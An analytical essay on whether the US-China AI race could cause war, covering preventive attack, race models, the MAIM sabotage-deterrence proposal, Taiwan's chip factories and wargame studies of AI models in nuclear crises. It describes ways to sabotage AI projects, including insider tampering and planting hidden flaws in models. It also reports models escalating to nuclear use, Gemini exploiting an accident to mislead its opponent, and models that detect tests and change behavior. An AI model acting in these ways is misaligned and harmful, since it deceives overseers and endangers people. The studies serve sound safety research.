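These two cases might be unusual. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps's 2010 article *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* covers a larger set, from 1941 to 2000, in which countries attacked other countries' nuclear programs or seriously considered it. Countries were more likely to do so when they had fought the other country before, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policies. The United States and China fought in Korea, and from Washington's point of view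 China meets the other two conditions as well.

But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries that didn't yet have nuclear weapons. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 is typical. The Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 also hit a country that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both can. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either of them going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as training an AI model.

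Rendall and colleagues also give a counterexample. In 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba, even though the Soviet Union could have retaliated. They think a government might accept a similar risk if it was evident that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. But the missiles were already in Cuba, and American aircraft had photographed them. President Kennedy also began with a blockade, which gave Soviet leaders time to back down. A government worried about a rival's AI would need a comparable option, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest it would turn to sabotage.

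### When a government can't see the shift coming

The example of A and B leaves out that B usually has to build something before the balance shifts. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro took this into account in their 2014 article *Known Unknowns*. If A can see B arming and is prepared to attack, B has a strong reason not to arm, so a large and visible shift may never begin. The danger comes when A can't tell what B is doing. B may then hope to arm in secret, and A may attack because of a mistaken suspicion. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the United States found no nuclear weapons program.

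A small change to the example shows how little suspicion can lead to an attack. Suppose A thinks B may have a secret project that would cut A's chance of winning from 60 percent to 30. Peace is worth up to 5.5 to A if there is no project and 2.8 if there is one. Attacking is worth 5 either way, so A attacks if it thinks the chance of a project is above about 19 percent. A government that attacked whenever its suspicion just passed that level would be wrong about four times out of five. If the loss from war were 50, no amount of suspicion would lead A to attack, provided A thought it could live with coming second.

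Debs and Monteiro's theory fits AI uncomfortably well, because satellites can find a data center but can't show what its computers are doing. Under the theory, a government could reassure its rival by not building the data center, but that is hard when it also wants the data center for its economy. China could give up a weapons factory to reassure the United States far more easily than it could give up AI.

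Even so, the people who have studied the question most directly think war is unlikely in absolute terms. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three ways the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks, might lead to a preventive war. They think a country is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another country from getting one.

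That second finding makes sense if seeing AGI at work is more convincing than predicting it. A country that has AGI knows what its rival is about to gain and might also have new means of attacking, while a country without it would have to start a war based on a forecast. But the clearest historical case of a monopoly, the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s, ended peacefully.

The risk of a preventive war depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, which would make such a war less likely. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, describes an awkward choice for people who work on AI policy. They can teach leaders how powerful AI might become, which could make a preventive attack more likely, or they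 can mostly avoid the subject and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Avoiding the subject looks less realistic every year. Donald Trump has already declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although that slogan falls far short of a belief strong enough to justify attacking China.

### Does coming second mean losing everything?

A government could act on that belief without attacking anybody, by rushing out an AI system it knows to be unsafe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which two countries would do exactly that. The first to deploy AGI wins a prize worth V, but the AI is safe only with probability π. If it isn't safe, each country suffers a catastrophe costing D. Deployment costs I, and the country that comes second gets a share S of the prize. Going first is worth

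(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and coming second is worth

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected damage from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a country goes first or second, so it doesn't affect which the country prefers. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe does 200 in damage, the AI has an even chance of being safe, and the loser gets none of the prize. Going first is then worth −60 and coming second −100. Each country would rather go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Doubling the damage changes the payoffs to −160 and −200, but going first is still better by 40, so the reason to hurry is just as strong.

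Tan calls this the "suicide region", where countries deploy AI even though they expect to lose from it. With these numbers, the region covers any prize worth between 20 and 220. A country has even more reason to go first if it trusts its own AI more than its rival's. If it thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, it will go first even if the prize is worthless. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by several heads of AI companies, including Amodei.

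The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy. If each could see that the other was waiting, neither would deploy, because doing so would mean losing 60 instead of nothing. Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model applies before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also concludes that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

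The disagreement is therefore partly about whether each country can monitor the other. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race. Near the end, though, monitoring might reveal that one country is about to succeed, which might lead the other to rush out an unsafe system.

Tan's argument also depends on the assumption that the loser gets almost nothing. He expects the first country with AGI to dominate the other militarily, politically and economically. If the second country got 40 percent of the prize in the example, both outcomes would be worth −80, and there would be no reason to hurry.

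To dominate totally, the leading country would have to disarm the other, or persuade it to surrender while it still has its missiles. The evidence on submarines, missile trucks and command systems suggests that disarming it would take several breakthroughs at once. According to the IAPS analysis, it is also doubtful that an early superintelligence could neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened. A country that came second could steal the winner's AI, buy some of its products and develop a similar model later. It would probably keep its independence, though it might lose markets, influence and perhaps a dispute over a third country.

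Even if Tan's assumption is wrong, it could be dangerous if a government believes it. A government that expected to lose everything by coming second might deploy an unsafe AI, as in the model. It might also attack, because in the earlier example, peace was as bad as nuclear war for leaders who expected a dominant rival to destroy their state. Convincing both governments that they could survive coming second might therefore do more to prevent a war than convincing them that AI is dangerous, because by Tan's logic they could already believe AI is dangerous and still race.

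### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan is probably the most likely place for AI to contribute to a preventive attack, because an attack there could slow a rival's AI without striking the rival's territory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including the ones Nvidia designs for AI. American companies can buy these chips freely, but American export controls limit what China can buy. If Chinese leaders thought these limits were making China weaker every year, they would be in A's position.

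It isn't obvious how much China would gain by attacking Taiwan's chip factories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 10 million AI chips and China has 2 million. The United States adds 5 million a year from Taiwan, and China adds 1 million a year from its own factories. In two years, the United States would have 20 million and China 4 million. If China destroyed the Taiwanese factories today, the United States would still have 10 million in two years, because its existing data centers would keep running. The attack would reduce the American advantage from 5:1 to 2.5:1, but it would also start a war.

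China would gain more by capturing the factories than by destroying them, but captured factories probably wouldn't work for long. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. The American military might also bomb them to keep them out of Chinese hands. Amodei told Patel that an invasion in which missiles destroyed all the factories was one of the few things that could delay a country of geniuses by ten years. He put the combined chance of such disruptions at about 5 percent.

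China claimed Taiwan long before the AI race began, and its leaders could decide whether to invade for reasons unrelated to chips. Rendall and colleagues argue only that the race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. This seems right, partly because the consequences that rule out an attack on the American or Chinese homeland are less certain in a conflict over Taiwan. Chinese leaders might expect a blockade of the island to stay limited and doubt that the United States would risk its own cities to break it.

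The factories TSMC is building in Arizona change these incentives over time. Once the United States can make enough advanced chips at home, destroying the Taiwanese factories will do much less damage to American AI, so China will have less reason to attack them. Until then, a Chinese government that wanted to use the factories against the United States would also have less and less time to do so. The new factories could also make Americans less willing to fight for Taiwan, so a Chinese government that cared mainly about the island itself might prefer to wait.

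## Could threats of sabotage restrain both sides?

A government worried about a rival's AI project could attack the project itself, possibly using only software, instead of attacking chip factories in Taiwan. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of such attacks could restrain both sides. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

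"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each state refrains from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

### From spying to missile strikes

The argument starts with rivals' fear that the only state with superintelligence might invent weapons so quickly that nuclear deterrence would no longer protect anyone else. Those rivals couldn't rely on its promises, and they would suffer too if it lost control of the AI. They would therefore rather disable the project than wait to see how it turned out.

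*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that the two countries could also carry out such sabotage. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars of hardware, in data centers that are too big and too hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The paper argues that a government that understood this would not try for dominance.

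Sabotage would come in stages. A worried state would begin by spying, then do secret damage, such as by having an insider tamper with a model. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. After that it could bomb the data center and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the other side several chances to back down.

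Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would need to work to keep deterrence by sabotage stable. They want governments to tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage, to build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to let each other verify what the data centers are doing. They also want governments to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible. If the United States moved its best AI into a bunker that hackers couldn't reach, China might have to choose between a much more violent attack and doing nothing.

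### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will behave as MAIM describes, and they argue that states should try to preserve it. A reader could accept the prediction and still think mutual sabotage is a terrible way to keep the peace.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the superpowers' present situation, but Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expect it to "become the default regime". The second description fits the evidence better. According to most reports, Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, with no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear policy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI a significant gap.

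The idea is nevertheless spreading among people who advise governments. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* covers a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on what Washington could do if China were about to reach AGI first. Stokes prefers cyberattacks and treats bombing as the last and most dangerous option. By contrast, Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of hype about how military AI will affect deterrence.

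Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS analysis of superintelligence and deterrence, has quantified the prediction. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is considering sabotage.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate, if the claims above it hold | Chance that all claims so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
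| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

These numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they also imply a chance of about 17 percent (42 minus 25) that only the last claim fails, meaning that China carries out damaging sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. The regime would then lead to a confrontation between nuclear powers about two times for every three times it worked, which is not very reassuring.

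China would fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling", the use of a decisive AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less sure that China would see the danger, because in 2025 it was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research would widen even a short lead.

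Delaney suggests that the United States could try to calm China's fears by training American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement that lacks this rule. He doubts that the United States would be willing to restrict itself that much.

### Could a rival see the project in time?

China would have to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centers are unreliable guides, because a new algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than its leading American competitors. The United States might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service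 and concluding that it was close to superintelligence.

Spies inside an AI company would see more than satellite images show. But a spy who can monitor a model may also be able to steal it, so the company has good reason to keep spies out or feed them false information. Arnold thinks spying is currently easier for China than for the United States, because American companies are less secure and Chinese counterintelligence faces fewer legal limits.

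Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and need no new reason to do so. They also say that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to reach superintelligence. That time matters because early warnings are often wrong.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is running a dangerous project. Analysts would raise an alarm 90 percent of the time if it were, and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. After an alarm, the chance that the project is real is

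(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1),

or about 32 percent. A second, independent warning would raise it to about 81 percent. A government that expected the project to take a year could wait for the second warning. If the project might take only weeks, it would have to act on a warning that was wrong two times out of three or risk being too late.

Inspections would reduce the errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to allow them. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, David Abecassis considers this circular because a state would already need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

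### Is there a line that triggers action?

Hendrycks's example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis objects that companies will approach this gradually. A model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too, and a company could hand AI one more task each month without ever appearing to cross a line. Once full automation was obvious, there might be little time left to stop it.

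Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold for a response. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney similarly argues that Russia can't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but would probably take more risks if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

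In both cases, though, the deterred state loses little by staying well away from the line. China gives up no business by leaving the American power grid alone. But AI companies make money by automating more of their work, and a company that stopped at a safe distance from a vague line would leave useful products to its competitors. Companies are more likely to keep automating until somebody objects.

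Early sabotage could itself communicate an objection. If China slightly damaged one American project, American leaders could learn what worried it. But they might misread the attack, for instance by concluding that China objected to the size of the data center when it objected to the research inside. Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, such as by limiting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Those limits would be easier to monitor, but they would also hold back AI that nobody had reason to fear.

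### How long would sabotage work?

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier copy if someone corrupts the current one. Destroying hardware with software is harder than corrupting a model. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have hit. American AI runs on varied equipment belonging to several companies, and operators could cut the power when they noticed an attack. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, but he hasn't seen the sabotage stop progress.

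Missiles could do more damage. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles have hit Amazon data centers and knocked some American military functions offline. But each country may have hundreds of AI-related targets, and Mazarr doubts that either government could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. A long-range missile would also be a very poor choice for a limited warning strike, because the country under attack couldn't tell from its flight whether the warhead was nuclear.

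Delaney raises an easier option for China, which could plant a hidden flaw in an American model or merely claim that it had. If the US military then couldn't trust the model with important work, the United States would lose much of its advantage even with every data center still running.

Mutual sabotage could give the United States and China more time to make AI safe without making the weaker country feel more secure. Suppose the United States is 12 months from superintelligence and China is 18 months away. China could erase the American lead without stopping the American project, by delaying it six months. But if the United States then delayed China's project by six months too, the United States would be 18 months away and China 24, which would restore the lead. To keep the gap closed, China would have to keep doing more damage than it suffered, while American engineers repaired each flaw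 it used.

### Would the target back down?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr at RAND point out that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in to a threat of sabotage or its rivals carry out the threat, so it might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

Some invented numbers show when that reasoning works. Let the project cost 10 and dominance be worth 100, and let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds. Trying is worth 100 × (1 − s) − 10, so the threat deters only if sabotage would succeed more than 90 percent of the time. If successful sabotage also came with other punishment worth 50, trying would be worth

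100 × (1 − s) − 10 − 50s,

and a 60 percent chance would be about enough. Adding punishment makes unreliable sabotage a better deterrent, but it means attacking things besides AI projects. MIRI considers this far more dangerous than simply denying a rival its project.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would help even if the other side persisted, because that side would have to spend money on protection instead of research and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also think a threat tied to the riskiest methods might steer the other side toward safer ones.

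A state that continues its project despite a threat of sabotage might also speed it up, which is more worrying. Mazarr expects that a state with superintelligence could block a rival's attack, so a state close to building it might rush to finish before the sabotage happens. The threat would then hasten the arrival of the superintelligence it was meant to prevent.

The target might also retaliate. The 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, as Wildeford and Delaney note, and China's leaders might consider American dominance less bad than nuclear war. *AI Security Priorities* recommends milder responses to attacks on American AI, such as sanctions. Either policy would make sabotage riskier and so weaken MAIM. A government could hardly promise to punish sabotage severely while accepting its rival's sabotage as a legitimate way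 to keep the peace.

American leaders may still decide that AI dominance isn't worth a war. Delaney thinks the American public cares much less about dominance than about avoiding a nuclear war, but he also expects some politicians to call any concession weakness. Much would depend on what China did with its own AI. If China damaged American projects while its own raced ahead, Washington would see the sabotage as an attempt to win. But if China offered to slow down too, American leaders could accept a deal and say it was for safety. This seems to be the most promising version of MAIM, because sabotage would enforce an agreement that both sides want.

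### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The resemblance in name can hide how differently the two threats work.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers action** | A nuclear attack | A judgment that a rival's AI project has become too dangerous |
| **How visible the trigger is** | Satellites and radar can detect missile launches | Data centers are visible, but the work inside them mostly isn't |
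| **How much damage the response does** | Enough to destroy a country | Probably a delay of months or years |
| **How long the threat lasts** | As long as enough weapons can survive an attack | Until the target repairs its flaws, protects its data centers or finishes the project |

Wildeford and Delaney also object that a victim might not know who had attacked it and might be unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't require either, because a company that expects someone to sabotage its project has reason to stop even if it will never learn who did it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. Those efforts are closer to MAIM's method than Cold War deterrence is, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons.

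Mazarr's more basic objection is that MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first, on evidence that will usually be unclear, whereas the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. He thinks each government would watch the other's AI with near paranoia, and that even a minor event could trigger an attack.

The two camps therefore give opposite advice about data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable, so that neither side can escape the threat of sabotage. Mazarr wants governments to hide, disperse and defend them, so that nobody is tempted to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors making AI more resilient. The case for vulnerability is stronger if one country could leap to dominance within months, because well-protected data centers would help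 it do so. If AI's military benefits arrive gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, vulnerable data centers would tempt rivals to attack without preventing much.

### If both countries already have the geniuses

MAIM is mainly a proposal for the period before anyone dominates, whereas Patel asked Amodei about a later situation in which both countries have very powerful AI. Even according to a defense of MAIM posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, states have less reason to sabotage each other if the gap between them will clearly stay small. MAIM would matter little in that case, but it would matter again if one side seemed about to pull ahead with a new generation of AI.

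Before either country has superintelligence, sabotage delays a model that doesn't exist yet. Once both have it, they can keep copies of their finished models in many places, so an attacker would have to destroy or disable the data centers that run them. Suppose each country has 50 million geniuses, and a surprise attack could shut down half of the other side's. Whichever country struck first would then have a two-to-one advantage. The same vulnerability that restrained both sides during the race would now give leaders in a crisis a reason to strike first.

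The threat of nuclear retaliation would still be a strong reason not to try. Two equal AI powers could also threaten to retaliate specifically for attacks on AI infrastructure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions this older idea, from Baum and colleagues, alongside MAIM. It is closer to ordinary nuclear deterrence than MAIM is, because the retaliation would respond to an attack rather than to AI progress. The threat works best if some data centers would survive an attack, which is a reason to protect them once both sides are equal.

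### How sabotage could look like the start of a war

In one hypothetical scenario, China is holding a large naval exercise around Taiwan when its intelligence services notice that an American AI company has sharply increased the power it uses at one site and has stopped its researchers from publishing. They conclude that the company has begun fully automated AI research, when it is actually training a model for its customers. Chinese leaders don't want a war, so they order hackers to disable the site's cooling system and leave no trace.

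The attack spreads further than they intended and also shuts down a neighboring data center that the US military uses to process satellite images and organize supplies. American officials see the military lose these functions while Chinese ships surround Taiwan, which is roughly what they would expect in the first hour of an invasion. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* warn that an AI system acting on its own in a military network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. In this scenario a government did order the attack, and American officials have to work out its purpose.

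The president sends more submarines to sea and puts bombers on alert. China takes this as preparation for a disarming strike and starts moving warheads from storage to its missile brigades. American satellites detect the convoys, which seem to confirm that China planned a war all along. Some advisers now want to attack before the warheads reach the launchers.

China could call and explain that it only wanted to break a cooling system, but a government starting an invasion might say the same thing to gain time. Calling would also mean admitting to an operation that China chose partly because it was deniable.

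This probably wouldn't end in war. Governments have put up with many cyberattacks without fighting, and both sides would still be afraid of retaliation. Keeping AI data centers away from military ones would have contained the damage, and Delaney lists this among the measures for people who favor MAIM. If the two governments had discussed the stages of sabotage beforehand, American officials might have considered the right explanation. The scenario requires a false warning, an attack that spreads and a crisis over Taiwan all at once, but these aren't independent. Chinese leaders would be most suspicious of American AI during such a crisis, and Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish to them once fighting over Taiwan had begun.

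## Could an accident or an AI system start the conflict?

The Chinese leaders in that scenario chose to attack but misjudged the consequences. A war could also start without anyone choosing it. Leaders might have to respond before they could check the facts or might take advice from an AI biased toward escalation, or AI agents might attack a foreign network without orders.

### Decisions too fast to check

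On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He couldn't be sure, but he thought a real American attack would use far more than five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning.

AI could help catch this kind of mistake by comparing a satellite's warning with radar data in seconds, which would leave people more of the half hour before impact to think. But it could also replace the person who notices that something is odd. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI short of superintelligence might overlook factors that people grasp intuitively.

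How a country uses the extra speed probably depends on how likely its weapons are to survive an attack. If leaders fear losing their missiles before they can assess a warning, they will be tempted to let a machine order the launch. A country with secure submarines has much less reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet Dead Hand system as a precedent.

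Conventional forces face a similar pressure. Suppose an officer takes a minute to approve each action by a group of drones, while the enemy's drones act every six seconds without approval. The enemy's drones then act ten times for each action the officer approves, which is the ratio Amodei gives for a country of geniuses. Officers would probably start approving whole plans instead of single actions. The two sides' AI systems could then fight for some time before anyone reviewed their actions.

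Something like this has happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points, most of which it soon regained. An exchange stopped the slide in one important contract by halting trading for five seconds, but nobody has the authority to halt both the American and Chinese armed forces.

An AI system could help start a conflict without controlling any weapons. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's systems could do so by amplifying leaders' blind spots, burying them in information during a crisis and speeding up escalation. Tong Zhao of Princeton, quoted by Jacobs in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, expects military planners to rely more on AI when time is very short. He also thinks it is unclear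 how much the major powers already use AI advice in real military decisions.

### What Biden and Xi agreed in 2024

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made some commitment to human control.

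The Lima statement usefully rules out an AI system that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but it doesn't define human control. A president with four minutes to decide, one recommended option and an AI warning that missiles are coming would still be making the decision. The statement also doesn't cover the AI systems that detect attacks, interpret intelligence and draw up the options.

The agreement also doesn't cover conventional weapons or cyberattacks, although an AI-controlled attack on a command network could convince a human to launch. Nor does it give either country a way to check that the other is complying. An inspector who visited a command bunker might see a person with a key but learn nothing about the software that would generate that person's instructions.

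### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

If AI systems are going to advise leaders, it matters what they tend to recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had the models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

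In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, a player threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the other's homeland.

| Share of its games in which a model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tactical nuclear use** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threat of strategic nuclear attack** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
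| **All-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Threats mostly failed to make the other side back down. After one model took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender.

The figures for all-out war include outcomes caused by simulated accidents. Payne's program sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, to imitate an unauthorized attack or a technical failure. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of such an accident, although it had already chosen a large nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

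The program caused the unintended escalation that Jacobs reports in 86 percent of the games and attributes to the models' own choices. It gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, and the two players together took about 31 actions in an average game. Even at 5 percent, 30 nuclear-level actions would produce at least one accident 79 percent of the time.

When an accident happened in the games, only the player who suffered it knew that it was unintended. In one game, Gemini reasoned that its accident had probably led its opponent to overestimate its willingness to take risks, and decided to use that impression to secure its territorial gains. A human government might be tempted to do the same, and its rival would then never hear that the attack had been a mistake.

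### Why the same model can look reckless or restrained

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a big enough territorial lead won the game. A player that made a concession would therefore probably lose territory, and a player that used nuclear weapons could win without losing points for its destroyed cities. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. People playing to win under these rules might also have used nuclear weapons often.

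Jensen and colleagues instead asked eight models, from American and Chinese developers, for advice on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In about half of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state in a crisis had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

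Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about escalation. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which reached tactical nuclear use in 64 percent of its games but almost never recommended nuclear use in answer to a single question.

Part of the difference comes from repeated choices. The highest rate of nuclear use that Jensen and colleagues found was 1.9 percent. At that rate, a model making 31 choices would have about a 45 percent chance of choosing a nuclear attack at least once, if each choice were independent. So advice that looks very safe one answer at a time could be dangerous in a crisis that requires dozens of decisions. The rules and the rivalry in Payne's game presumably explain much of the rest.

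The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. They were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the questions a model picked a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A president might notice the inconsistency by asking twice, but would probably ask only once with four minutes to decide.

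The models also gave different advice to different countries. Across the models, the average share of nuclear options was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and the models sometimes cited China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models also recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. American and Chinese officials could therefore ask the same model the same question and get different answers.

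Deadlines had the most worrying effect. In Payne's games without a time limit, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was restrained, even passive. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from other differences between the scenarios, but a fast war between AI-assisted forces would involve many deadlines.

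### How people compare

Neither study included human players, but an older one did. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis.

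GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more warlike than the experts in some ways and less in others. Before the misfire, they were more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. After the misfire, the differences showed no clear pattern.

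The president's instructions were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order, but adding them made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Telling a model that its team consisted of pacifists, or of aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the team did. The simulated discussions also had what Lamparth and colleagues call "a farcical harmony". Disagreement is one of the main reasons to have a team of advisers, so this would be a serious fault in a real one.

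In a still earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run invented countries that could trade, negotiate, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. Those models are several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as evidence that the problem predates the models Payne tested.

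### From a game to a government

We can't estimate how likely a war is from these experiments. A model in a game faces no real losses, and it may detect that the crisis is simulated. According to Rendall and colleagues, leading AI systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior. That could make a model more aggressive in a game than in a real crisis, or better behaved in a safety test than in either. A defense ministry would also use its own instructions, documents and software, any of which might change the model's advice.

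Researchers also don't know why the models escalate. League and Dawson (2026) say so in the title of their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know. We Should Find Out.*, which describes their own wargame between two AI-run nuclear powers with a border dispute. The cause matters because better instructions might help if models escalate when the rules reward it, but the behavior would be much harder to remove if they learned it from decades of books about nuclear strategy.

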